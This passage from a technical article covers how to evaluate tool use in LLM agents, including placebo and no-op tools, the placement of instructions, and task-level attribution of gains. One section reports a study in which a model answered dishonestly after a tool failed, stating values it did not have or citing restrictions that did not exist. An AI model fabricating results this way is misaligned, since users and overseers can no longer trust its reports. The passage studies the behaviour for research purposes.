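One part of the study has a complete two-by-two design, but it crosses instructions with labels on the search results, not with the tool itself. The researchers labeled wrong results as low or high reliability, with or without an instruction to consider the label. The figures are average adoption rates.

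| | Low-reliability label | High-reliability label |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about labels | 73.8% | 74.6% |
| Instruction to consider labels | 70.3% | 74.9% |

The difference between the labels is 0.8 points without the instruction and 4.6 with it, an interaction of 3.8 points. Only the difference with the instruction is statistically significant, which suggests an interaction but doesn't show that the interaction itself is significant. A developer who tested the labels without the instruction would probably conclude that they don't work.

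### Where the instructions go

The same instructions can have different effects in different parts of the prompt. Anthropic found that long or complex instructions for the think tool worked better in the system prompt than in the tool's description, though it gave no figures. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) reports that even the order and number of tool descriptions can change computer-use agents' tool use and scores.

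*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026) is the largest controlled test of instruction placement. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios with instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as requests for different formats for the same field name, and reviewed every batch themselves. They kept the wording fixed and varied how each instruction reached the model. Fourteen open-weight models produced 1,887,356 scored replies. Most ran both with and without thinking, giving 26 combinations of model and setting.

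When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, compared with 23% to 63% when the instructions were in separate messages. Moving a tool instruction from the end of the system prompt to the beginning, or into its own message, may therefore change whether the agent follows it.

Instructions were sometimes less effective in the system prompt than in a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the researchers sent a policy first, either in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or as the same labeled text in a user message. In all 26 combinations, the policy prevailed less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

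The researchers don't attribute this loss to the system message alone. Every model's prompt format put tool definitions in the same part of the prompt as the policy, so moving the policy to a user message also moved it away from the definitions. The loss didn't appear in any of the 26 combinations in formatting tasks, which offered no task tools. The nearby definitions may therefore be part of the cause, although the tasks differ in other ways too. If so, adding a tool could weaken instructions already in the system prompt, even if their wording stays the same.

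These results come from open-weight models and mostly from one-line instructions written to conflict. They show which instruction a model follows, not how much a useful instruction improves a score when nothing contradicts it. But conflicts are easy to create by accident. For example, a system prompt might tell the warehouse agent to use the calculator for all arithmetic while the task prompt asks for an immediate answer. The agent is unlikely to point out the conflict, since the models flagged or hedged one in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions.

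In a two-by-two test, the new instructions should therefore be in the same place with and without the tool. General advice belongs in the system prompt, because anything in the tool's description disappears when the evaluator removes the tool. In the SWE-bench test, the advice about comparing several fixes would move from the think tool's description to the system prompt. To check whether placement matters, an evaluator could repeat the four modes with the instructions in a user message and see whether the interaction between tool and instructions changes.

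## Does the gain come from what the tool returns or from having the tool?

Even when the instructions match, a gain could come from the tool's results or from its definition and the calling procedure. An evaluator can separate these effects by running a third mode with a fake tool.

### Placebo tools and no-op tools

The fake can be a no-op tool, which returns an empty or fixed reply, or a placebo tool, which returns realistic but irrelevant content.

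| | Real tool | Placebo tool | No-op tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the prompt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Agent can make calls | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Replies of normal length and format | yes | yes | no | no |
| Useful results | yes | no | no | no |

The agent's score with the real tool minus its score with the placebo measures what the useful content adds. The placebo score minus the no-op score measures the effect of reading normal-looking but irrelevant replies. The no-op score minus the score without a tool measures the effect of the tool's definition and the calling procedure. Neither fake holds the agent's behavior constant, because an agent that gets useless replies may call the tool repeatedly or stop calling it. The evaluator should therefore publish the number of calls in each mode.

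Some tools are easier to fake than others. If the warehouse agent had a search tool for delivery records, the placebo version could return records of other deliveries. A placebo calculator would misinform the agent, because any number other than 66,280 is a wrong answer to 1,847 × 36 − 212, so the no-op is usually the better choice for a calculator.

The content of a placebo determines what it controls for. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent chooses between actions using a note for each one that predicts what it would do. One control replaces every note with a neutral sentence cut to the same length, which keeps only the amount of text constant. Another shuffles the real notes so that each is paired with an action it wasn't written for, which also preserves their style and plausibility.

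A skill's length alone can lower a model's scores. *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a benchmark of skills for web development, found that for some models an irrelevant skill of equal length caused most of the loss seen with the relevant one. For other models, length made no difference, but the skill's content lowered their scores.

It is also hard to write a placebo that has no effect. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested a news-writing skill against general advice on news writing, matched for length but without the rules that the scoring checked. The advice still led models to use forms that they almost never produced without it. The paper concludes that a control that can't help must come from an unrelated activity. A comparison with general advice on the same activity tests whether the specific rules add anything to that advice.

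A placebo tests very little if agents ignore it. *Cortex* (2026) planted placebo skills among the candidates in a system that decides which skills a coding agent should keep. The agents never opened the placebos in those tests, so the results don't show how the system would judge a placebo that an agent had read.

### Random code in place of search results

*How Do Small Coding Agents Use Code Graphs and Embeddings?* (Bellam, 2026) used placebo tools in a large test of coding agents. Each agent received a GitHub issue, usually a bug report, and the Python project it concerned. The agent had to list the functions, methods or classes that needed changing, without writing the fix.

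The baseline agent could search the code for text, read files and list folders. The full agent also had three tools that Bellam calls structural: one searches for code by meaning, one looks up a definition by name, and one lists the code connected to a given function, such as the functions that call it. In the placebo mode, the agent had the same three tools with the same names, argument formats and budget. Their output had the usual headers and number of lines, but every function or class in it was picked at random from the same project. The ordinary text search and file reader still worked.

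The system prompt was the same in all modes. It told the agent to explore "with the tools" and named only the tool for submitting an answer, so it didn't need editing when the other tools changed. The study tested nine open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on 500 main tasks, with five runs per task in each mode. A run succeeded if the agent's ten highest-ranked answers included the code that the real fix changed.

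Adding and subtracting the placebo score divides the gain in two:

> real − baseline = (real − placebo) + (placebo − baseline)

The first bracket is the effect of the information the tools return, and the second is the effect of having tools that return none. Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.9% with the baseline tools, 16.6% with the real structural tools and about 6.9% with the placebo:

> 16.6 − 8.9 = (16.6 − 6.9) + (6.9 − 8.9)
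>
> +7.7 = +9.7 − 2.0

Bellam also reports an information share, which is the first bracket divided by the whole gain. Here it is 9.7 / 7.7, or about 1.26. The share is above 1 because the agent did worse with random results than with no structural tools, so the useful results had to make up for that loss as well as produce the gain.

The table gives the results for all nine models in percentage points. Some rows, including Qwen3-1.7B's, are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

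| Model | Real − baseline | Real − placebo | Placebo − baseline | Information share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +5.8 | +6.0 | −0.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +7.7 | +9.8 | −2.0 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.1 | +9.3 | +0.8 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | +6.8 | +5.7 | +1.1 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | +7.3 | +7.2 | 0.0 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.6 | +2.1 | +0.4 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | +8.1 | +12.5 | −4.4 | 1.55 |
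| Gemma 4 E4B | +6.6 | +5.4 | +1.1 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +1.2 | +1.2 | −0.1 | not meaningful |

The real tools beat the placebo for eight of the nine models, after a correction for testing nine at once. The exception, Gemma 4 12B, failed to submit any answer in more than half of its runs, so its result is weak evidence about the tools. The placebo clearly changed the scores of only two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 4 E2B, and lowered both. For the other seven, the 95% intervals for the placebo's effect include zero and stay within 3 points of it. The share of the gain for Qwen3-32B is too uncertain to use (0.23 to 2.08) because that model's gain is so small.

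The losses of 2.0 and 4.4 points probably overstate the harm from merely having the tools. For both models, and for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the placebo reduced how often the agent came across the right code. Bellam attributes this to the agent looking at random functions instead of exploring usefully. An agent with working tools would not be harmed in this way, so the comparison with the placebo would therefore overstate what the information adds. For Gemma 4 E2B, the 8.1-point gain over the baseline is the safer figure to quote.

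A tool can beat its placebo without being useful. On 300 tasks created after the models' release, the real tools gave Qwen3-32B no measurable gain over the baseline (+0.7 points, interval −1.4 to +2.7), but they still beat the placebo. To show that a tool is useful, a study therefore needs to compare it with the baseline as well as the placebo.

### Did the tools find the code or teach the answer format?

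The structural tools print each location in the exact form the agent has to submit, such as "pkg/mod.py:Class.method", so they might raise the score by showing the agent how to format its answer. The placebo prints names in the same form and could help in the same way.

To limit this effect, the main scoring repairs common mistakes, for example by converting a line number into the function that contains it. Under strict scoring, which makes no repairs, the tools add 12.7 points instead of 7.7 for Qwen3-1.7B, and 17.6 instead of 8.1 for Gemma 4 E2B. Much of the gain under strict scoring therefore came from formatting rather than from finding code.

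Bellam also scored whether the agent's first five answers included the right file, because that doesn't depend on how the agent writes a function's name. All nine models scored higher with the real tools than with the placebo, by 2.1 to 21.1 points.

In another check, limited to runs that contained at least one valid location, the gain fell to 2.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.4 for Qwen3-4B, and neither is statistically significant. But the tools affect which runs contain a valid location, so this check compares different sets of runs. Bellam considers the file measure cleaner, which seems right, although finding a file is easier than finding the function.

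### Showing the agent the right code

If the information causes the gain, supplying it without the structural tools should help too. Bellam tested this on five models by scripting the baseline agent's first text search. The search returned ten lines, up to three of which showed the code to be changed. In the control runs, those lines showed other code.

Giving the models the correct lines of code raised the score by 6.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.4 for Qwen3-4B and 21.4 for Qwen3-32B. On tasks where a model's baseline runs had never found the right code, the increases were 7.7, 20.3 and 27.7 points. So the smallest model usually failed to use the correct lines even when it was given them.

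Qwen3-32B gained little from the real tools because it already found all the relevant code in 63% of runs with the baseline tools. The structural tools raised this only to 70%, but for Qwen3-4B they raised it from 37% to 61%. In a second harness, where Qwen3-32B found the code less than half as often on its own, the same tools added 10.2 points.

Another experiment left the structural tools working and replaced only the lines that showed the right code. This is a milder control than the placebo, because the rest of the output can still guide the agent. Replacing those lines lowered the score by 8.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 9.9 for Gemma 4 E2B. In the four models where the share could be estimated, the loss was 76% to 122% of the tools' gain. Together with the placebo results, this is good evidence that the gain came from seeing the right code.

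### Registration and a change of wording

Preregistration means publicly fixing the claims and analysis before seeing the results. Bellam froze the design on October 28, 2026, added the placebo mode the same day, and froze a revised version on October 31. The main runs took place from November 1 to 3. Bellam registered the study with OSF, a public registry, on November 3, after those runs had finished but before opening any of the outputs the registration covered.

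The registration therefore came after the data existed. It still protects against choosing claims to fit the results, provided no one had read the outputs by then, and the dated public versions of the design support that. It doesn't cover the scripted search or the replaced lines, which Bellam planned on November 6, after reading the main results.

One of the registered claims was that Qwen3-4B with the structural tools would score no more than 5 points below Qwen3-32B without them. To pass, the lower bound of the estimated difference had to be above −5. On 1,250 tasks it was −6.0, so the claim failed. Bellam then compared the original prompt with two rewordings, also fixed in advance, on the 500 main tasks:

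| System prompt | 4B with tools minus 32B without | Lower bound | Claim holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.4 | −9.6 | no |
| First rewording | −4.3 | −6.6 | no |
| Second rewording | −0.4 | −2.6 | yes |

The original prompt begins "You are a code localization agent", and the second rewording begins with an instruction to read the issue and find where the fix belongs. All three prompts ask for the same ranked list in the same format. Both models had the same prompt in every row, yet the answer to the registered question depends on which row the evaluator ran. If rewording can shift this comparison by 7 points, it might also change the gains and placebo effects in the main table, many of which are smaller than that.

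### The "tool-use tax"

Zhang and colleagues, whose calculator study appeared in the first section, used a no-op tool instead of a placebo. They concluded that tool use carries a "tax", a loss caused by the calling procedure that the tool's results may not offset. Qwen3-4B had the largest loss. The table shows its accuracy on the padded school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on similarly padded questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several passages.

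| Mode | GSM8K | Change | HotPotQA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.44 | | 74.79 | |
| Tool-style format, no tool | 84.84 | −0.60 | 70.92 | −3.87 |
| No-op tool | 30.64 | −54.20 | 56.69 | −14.23 |
| Real tool | 52.08 | +21.44 | 72.32 | +15.63 |

The changes add up to the difference between the first and last rows:

> GSM8K: −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36
>
> HotPotQA: −3.87 − 14.23 + 15.63 = −2.47

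Qwen3-4B's small net loss on HotPotQA is the sum of two larger effects that nearly cancel. For the other two models, all the effects were small. Qwen3-32B lost 1.12 points overall and GPT-4.1-mini lost 0.62, and neither lost more than 2 points when the no-op tool was added. Zhang and colleagues suggest that arithmetic is more fragile because one broken step ruins every later one. On HotPotQA the passages were in the prompt, so a model that got nothing from its search tool could still read them. Part of Qwen3-4B's larger drop may also come from the scoring, which required an exact match from that model but accepted any answer containing the right phrase from the other two.

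The irrelevant sentences don't explain the loss on GSM8K, although the paper presents the tax as a problem of noisy input. On the original problems, without the added sentences, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 91.00% with plain reasoning to 51.20% with the calculator. That loss of 39.80 points is larger than the average loss of 33.36 points.

### How much of the tax comes from the no-op tool?

The tool-using agent's prompt tells it to call the calculator for "ALL arithmetic" and not to compute in its head. If the no-op runs used this prompt, as the design implies, an agent that followed it could not solve the problem. Some of the 54.20 points would then come from forbidding mental arithmetic while supplying a calculator that doesn't work.

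The two prompts also differ in when the model reasons. The plain-reasoning prompt requires written steps before the answer. The tool prompt's answer format puts the final answer first and a brief explanation after it, so the model may commit to an answer before working it out.

In another mode of the study, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever expression the model sent, which gives some idea of how the calling procedure affects accuracy when the replies are good. Qwen3-4B scored 89.20%, higher than with plain reasoning, so it could handle the procedure well enough to pass on a correct result. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.24%, compared with 90.72% for plain reasoning. Misleading replies can't explain that drop, so for GPT-4.1-mini, some of the accuracy lost by adding the tool seems to come from the procedure or its prompt.

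The working calculator mostly helped Qwen3-4B on problems it could solve without a tool but got wrong with the no-op tool. Across 2,500 versions of the problems, the model got 673 right with the real calculator and wrong with the no-op. It also solved 603 of those (89.6%) by plain reasoning, so the calculator helped it solve only 70 that it had not solved without one.

Different prompting recovered much of the loss. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when the agent was about to stop too early. When the classifier triggered, the harness prompted the agent to reason in words about which numbers it needed and then calculate again. On a held-out set of problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 50.64% to 74.88%, compared with 82.64% for plain reasoning. The loss therefore can't be a fixed effect of calling tools.

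*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wording of a fake tool's reply matters too. The researchers forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and then returned an unusable reply. Each of the 688 questions required a value that only the tool could supply, such as an account balance. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it stated an unsupported value or attributed the failure to a restriction that didn't exist.

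| Reply from the tool | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Reports an error or a timeout | 0.0% |
| Reports success but is empty | 8.1% |
| Reports success but the value is corrupted | 23.3% |
| Reports success but the value is redacted | 45.3% |

These rates come from one model and one prompt, and they don't transfer directly to mathematics problems, which a model can solve without the tool. But they suggest that a no-op tool should return an error. However, an agent whose calculator returns an error may go back to ordinary reasoning, and the test would then miss the harm from relying on the tool. An evaluator could run one version that returns an error and another that returns an empty success message, then use the difference in scores to estimate the harm done by the misleading message.

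### The same steps in a different order

Both studies add components in only one order, and the effect attributed to each component depends on that order, as it did for the warehouse calculator and its instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' order, the calculator's results add 21.44 points to Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K. If the evaluator instead pasted the correct intermediate sums into the plain-reasoning prompt first and then added the calling procedure, the results could add at most 14.56 points, because plain reasoning already scores 85.44%. The net loss would still be 33.36 points, but it would combine a smaller gain from the results with a smaller loss from the procedure.

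Bellam also ran Qwen3-1.7B with subsets of the structural tools. The model scored 18.8% with only the search by meaning and 11.2% with only the graph tools (the name lookup and the list of connected code), compared with 16.6% with all three tools and 8.9% at baseline.

| Order | Credit to search by meaning | Credit to graph tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first | +9.9 | −2.2 | +7.7 |
| Graph tools first | +5.4 | +2.3 | +7.7 |

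The graph tools seem to help when added in one order and hurt when added in the other. Neither effect is statistically significant after correction, so it is uncertain whether they help or hurt, but the order also changes the gain attributed to semantic search by almost half.

The Shapley value averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. With two components, it equals the main effect. Here it is about 7.65 points for the search by meaning and 0.05 for the graph tools. *AgentSHAP* (2025) calculates Shapley values for an agent's tools, but it scores each response made with some of the tools by its similarity to the response made with all of them, so a tool that makes the response worse could rank as important.

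Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, calculated Shapley values for five parts of an agent by running all 32 combinations. On HotPotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, tool use accounted for 70% of the sum of the absolute Shapley values. These values are averages, and a part's effect can depend on which others are present. Adding a self-review step to an agent with tools lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten runs. When the agent also had instructions to reason step by step, adding self-review barely changed the score (0.215 to 0.220). Liu's design has no placebo, so the value for tool use combines the effect of what the tools returned with the effect of having them.

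### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' results differ most sharply for Qwen3-4B, a model used in both. Adding tools that returned nothing useful raised its score by 0.8 points in Bellam's study but lowered it by 54.20 and 14.23 points in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

Differences between the baselines explain part of this. Bellam's baseline agent already called tools to search, read files and submit its answer. The calling procedure therefore hindered it in every mode, and that effect cancels out of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues started from a model that called no tools, so they measured how much adding the first one hindered it. Paturi and colleagues also gave a first tool to models that had none, and several of those models stopped answering questions they could answer without it.

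The agents also had different alternatives when the fake tool didn't work. Bellam's agent could go back to its text search, which still worked. The mathematics agent had only the calculator and was told not to work without it. The HotPotQA agent was between these two because it still had the passages in its prompt, and the size of its loss was also between theirs.

Bellam's agents also had lower baseline accuracy, which limited how far it could fall. Qwen3-4B found the right code in only 11.4% of baseline runs, so no placebo could have lowered its accuracy by 54 points. Relative to baseline, Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy fell by about 30% with Bellam's placebo, while Qwen3-4B's fell by about 64% on GSM8K with the no-op calculator. The gap is smaller in relative terms, but it remains.

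A developer adding one more tool to a working agent is closer to Bellam's setup, where merely having the tool reduced performance little or not at all for most models. Someone giving a plain chatbot its first tool has more reason to worry about this loss, though the mathematics figure is probably too high for a prompt that lets the model do its own arithmetic. An evaluator could measure the overestimate by rerunning the no-op calculator test without the ban on mental arithmetic and with the reasoning placed before the answer.

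## Did the tool matter in the tasks the agent solved?

An agent can call a tool and answer correctly without having needed the call. In an example from *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent was asked what a glove in a photo of street food was made of. The agent wrote and ran a short Python program, then answered. But the program only displayed the original photo again, and a model without tools got the answer right on its first try. An evaluator has to run the same task without the tool to find out whether a call mattered.

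### Four groups of tasks

Running each task once in each mode sorts the tasks into four groups: solved in both modes, only with the tool, only without it, or in neither. The gain in score depends on just two of them:

> gain = share solved only with the tool − share solved only without it

Here are invented results for two calculators, each tested on 100 warehouse questions:

| | Both modes | Only with | Only without | Neither | Total with | Total without |
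|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator A | 58 | 2 | 2 | 38 | 60 | 60 |
| Calculator B | 35 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 60 | 60 |

Neither calculator changes the total score. Removing calculator A would make little difference, but calculator B changes the outcome of half the questions. If those changes are real and the team can predict which questions B helps with, offering it only on those would raise the score to 85.

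Real tools also produce changes in both directions. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models nine tools for examining images, searching the web and running code. GPT-6 Astra's average score on 23,700 questions about images rose from 70.7 to 77.0. The tools and their harness corrected 2,336 wrong answers and made 700 correct answers wrong.

### Two agents that "think with images"

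Guo and colleagues sorted questions in this way for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two small open models that write and run code while reasoning about a picture. The code might crop the picture, enlarge a detail or do a calculation. The questions came from 15 benchmarks covering real-world photos, text in images, charts and mathematics. The researchers compared each agent with two settings that had no tools:

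- The Tool-Free Agent is the same model with a prompt that forbids code and asks it to reason in text.
- The Pure-Text Reasoner is a separate model, trained on material from DeepEyesV2's training data. A larger model first rewrote 53,000 worked solutions to remove the tool calls, and a further 30,000 questions served for reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers.

Tools had no consistent effect on scores. They raised DeepEyesV2 from 83.3% to 88.1% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, but lowered it from 866 to 814 out of 1,000 on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. Of the questions DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, it also solved 93.2% in at least one non-tool setting. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

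The next table covers only questions on which the agent called a tool. DeepEyesV2 called one on 28,144 questions, nearly the whole set, but Thyme did so on only 804.

| Outcome (% of questions with a call) | DeepEyesV2 vs Tool-Free Agent | DeepEyesV2 vs Pure-Text Reasoner | Thyme vs Tool-Free Agent | Thyme vs Pure-Text Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 52.3 | 52.0 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
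| Right only with tools | 9.3 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Right only without tools | 9.4 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Wrong in both | 29.0 | 28.0 | 20.3 | 17.0 |

DeepEyesV2 correctly answered about 2,600 questions that its Tool-Free version got wrong, but it got about as many wrong that the Tool-Free version answered correctly. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents learned how to call tools more reliably than they learned when a tool's result would change the answer.

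Reading the logs isn't enough to tell whether a call was needed. The researchers had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, label what each call contributed, and checked 40% of the labels by hand. On one benchmark of high-resolution photos, Qwen labeled all 100 of Thyme's calls genuine contributions, meaning that the result was new, correct and correctly used, yet 25 of those 100 answers were wrong. Thyme correctly answered two questions that the Tool-Free Agent had gotten wrong, but gave wrong answers to eight that the Tool-Free Agent had gotten right.

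### Keeping only the call or only the result

Guo and colleagues also edited the agents' finished runs and had the model answer again. One edit kept the tool call, including its code, and replaced the result with an empty placeholder. The other kept the result and deleted the call. The table shows how often each edited version agreed with the original agent, meaning both were right or both were wrong.

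| Agreement (%) | DeepEyesV2: tool-free | Call only | Result only | Thyme: tool-free | Call only | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world photos | 82.9 | 90.0 | 82.8 | 92.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Text in images | 90.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| Charts | 83.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| Mathematics and logic | 76.8 | 82.9 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 89.6 |

DeepEyesV2's answers changed least when it kept the tool call. On ChartQA it scored 87.1% with the call alone, a point below the full agent, and 80.2% with the result alone. The researchers infer that the format of the call matters more to this agent than the result. But the code in a call can contain the numbers the model read from a chart and the formula for combining them, so keeping the call also keeps part of the reasoning.

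Deleting the tool call also leaves a result with no explanation of where it came from. This apparently hurt DeepEyesV2's performance on DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, where it scored 48.4% with the result alone and 57.9% with no tools.

For Thyme, keeping the result gave slightly higher agreement, which the researchers take to mean that Thyme relies more on results. Thyme made too few calls to support this for most of the tasks. In mathematics and logic, it called a tool on fewer than 1% of questions, yet both edited versions disagreed with the original on more than 10%. Most of that disagreement must have come from something other than the edits, such as random variation between runs.

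Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, used a placebo instead of an empty result. When an agent asked to enlarge part of a picture, the harness returned a random part of the same picture. Thyme's accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points on any of five benchmarks. The accuracy of Mini-o3, another image agent, fell from 87.8% to 23.6% on V\*, which tests the ability to find small details. Some of that fall came from runs that never reached an answer, since 84.8% of them used up their allowed calls.

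Wang and colleagues also traced the gains from tools to particular runs. On V\*, tools added 6.9 points to Qwen3-VL-8B's score. The 20.9% of runs classed as using the tool well contributed 7.6 points, and the rest contributed small losses. This concentration is partly a result of the method, because a run is classed as using the tool well only if a returned image moved the model towards the correct answer, and such runs are more likely to end correctly.

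### How much does the overlap prove?

The 93.2% and 96.0% figures count a question as solvable without tools if either non-tool setting solved it, which gives the non-tool side two chances. If each setting independently had a 50% chance of solving a question, at least one would solve it 75% of the time. Counting only the Tool-Free Agent's successes, the overlap calculated from the paper's benchmark-level figures is about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme. The Pure-Text Reasoner is also a different model, so its successes don't show that DeepEyesV2 would have solved those questions without the tool. They are still relevant to deciding whether to train a model to use tools.

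Random variation also puts tasks in the wrong group. Suppose a tool has no effect and the agent solves a task half the time. After one run in each mode, that task has a 25% chance of landing in each of the four groups. So the 9.3% and 9.4% in DeepEyesV2's table could come from a tool that often helps and equally often harms, or from one that does almost nothing.

A repeated baseline run would help to separate these explanations. Let *p* be the chance that the agent solves a task without the tool and *q* the chance that it solves it with the tool. If the runs are independent, then, averaging over all tasks:

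> solved with the tool, missed by the baseline = average of q(1 − p)
>
> solved by a second baseline run, missed by the first = average of p(1 − p)
>
> difference = average of (q − p)(1 − p)

The difference is zero if the tool has no effect, and tasks that the baseline usually fails count most toward it. If a second run of the Tool-Free Agent solved another 9% of the questions, random variation could explain almost all of the apparent repairs. If it solved another 2%, the tool would account for most of the repairs and, by the same reasoning, most of the damage. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations, and no score changed by more than 1.3 points. But a stable total can hide many individual changes, as it does for calculator B.

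Thyme's results suggest that many answers change for reasons other than tool calls. By the paper's figures, Thyme solved about 1,460 questions that its Tool-Free version missed, but called a tool on only about 36 of them. Random variation and the change of prompt must explain nearly all the others. The 96.0% overlap is also weak evidence about what Thyme's tools contribute, because in most of those runs Thyme had tools and didn't use them.

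A high overlap may also reflect the choice of benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL, the base model for DeepEyesV2, already scores 86.2% on ChartQA without tools, which leaves little room for a tool to improve the score. The overlap for DeepEyesV2 was 99.3% on OCRBench but only 74.3% on MathVision, a harder set of mathematics problems. But difficulty alone doesn't make a tool useful. On *VisualNeedle* (2026), a hard test of visual search, the earlier DeepEyes agent scored 9.00% without tools and 7.67% with them. Tools add more when the answer isn't in the picture. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 28.0% to 53.7% on MMSearch-Plus, a benchmark that requires searching the web.

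These comparisons can't rule out that tools mattered during training. According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), DeepEyes' accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3% while it was learning to use them. That rise may have little to do with the tools. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained each of two models both with and without a cropping tool, then tested them without it. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it, and Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent trained with tools banned scored 1.1 points lower than one that used them early in training and then stopped.

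### Offering a tool and using it

Comparing two modes measures the average effect of offering the tool across all tasks, including those on which the agent never calls it. Developers often want to know how much the tool helps when the agent uses it. Among runs with the tool available, comparing those that called it with those that didn't is misleading, because agents tend to call tools on harder tasks.

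Suppose the warehouse agent calls its calculator on 100 of the 200 questions, with these invented results:

| Questions | Correct without the calculator | Correct with the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on which the agent called it | 54 | 60 |
| 100 on which it did not | 80 | 80 |
| All 200 | 134 | 140 |

Comparing the same questions across the two modes shows that the calculator raised the agent's accuracy by 6 points. Within the calculator mode alone, the tool seems to have lowered accuracy by 20 points, because the agent got 60% right when it called the tool and 80% right when it didn't.

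Zhou and colleagues' results could be misread in the same way. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.3 on questions where it opened a web page, well below its average of 77.0, but it had scored only 28.9 on those same questions without tools. The 33.4-point gain measures the effect of the whole harness, because the model may also have used other tools on those questions.

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. Their standard method is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares patients by randomly assigned group, whether or not they received the treatment. *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* gives an example with 100 patients assigned to surgery and 100 assigned to medication alone. Thirty die in each group, so surgery makes no difference. But 15 of the deaths in the surgery group happen before the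 operation. Leaving those patients out would lower that group's death rate to 15 out of 85, or 18%, and make surgery look effective.

Patients who follow their treatment also differ from those who don't, even when the treatment is a placebo. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo had 1.56 times the death rate of women who took more. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, argue that researchers can correct for such differences with the right statistical methods. Evaluators of agents have an easier option because they can repeat the same task with and without the tool, which medical researchers can't do with a patient's illness.

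Comparing the two modes on all tasks is equivalent to intention-to-treat analysis. It helps a developer decide whether to offer the tool, and it counts any harm on tasks where the agent doesn't call it. The measured effect is usually smaller than the effect on tasks where the agent calls the tool, because the other tasks dilute it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes the same dilution when some people who are offered AI tools don't use them.

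### Estimating the effect among users

If offering the tool changes nothing on tasks where the agent doesn't call it, the effect among users follows from a simple division:

> effect when used = effect of offering ÷ share of tasks with a call

For the warehouse agent, this gives 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points, which matches the table. The calculation works only if the baseline has no access to the tool and the agent calls the tool often enough. Thyme called tools on under 3% of questions, so dividing by that share would multiply any error in the effect of offering them by about 35.

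Presence effects violate the assumption. Suppose the calculator mode had the same scores as before, but the baseline got 50 of the called questions and 84 of the others right. The totals would still be 134 and 140, and the division would still give 6 points. But the calculator would have added 10 points where the agent called it, and its presence would have lowered the score by 4 points elsewhere.

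An evaluator can check this assumption by comparing the modes on only the tasks in which the agent didn't call the tool. Zhou and colleagues did this for five models and found differences from −1.8 to +1.8 points, so the assumption was roughly right for their harness. The assumption would be badly wrong for some of the models in Paturi and colleagues' study of unnecessary tools.

Ma and colleagues avoid the assumption by splitting the overall difference into four parts: answers corrected with a tool call, corrected without one, made wrong with a call and made wrong without one. They also tested models that could see the tool's definition but couldn't run it. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 48.4% with no tool, 42.6% with the definition alone and 42.2% with the working tool, so it lost nearly as much when it couldn't run the tool as when it could. Qwen3-VL averaged 53.0%, 40.0% and 61.2% in the same three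 conditions. Its tool appears to add 8.2 points over the baseline with no tool and 21.2 points over the definition alone.

Jarmak instead drops tasks on which the agent never called the tool. In one case, an agent worked for 41 turns without a call, and Jarmak removed the task because both modes "had effectively received the same treatment." This focuses the comparison on tasks where the tool could have returned something useful. But only one mode included the tool's definition, and dropping such tasks hides any effect the definition had. An evaluator can keep both pieces of information by reporting the result for all tasks first, and then for those with a call.

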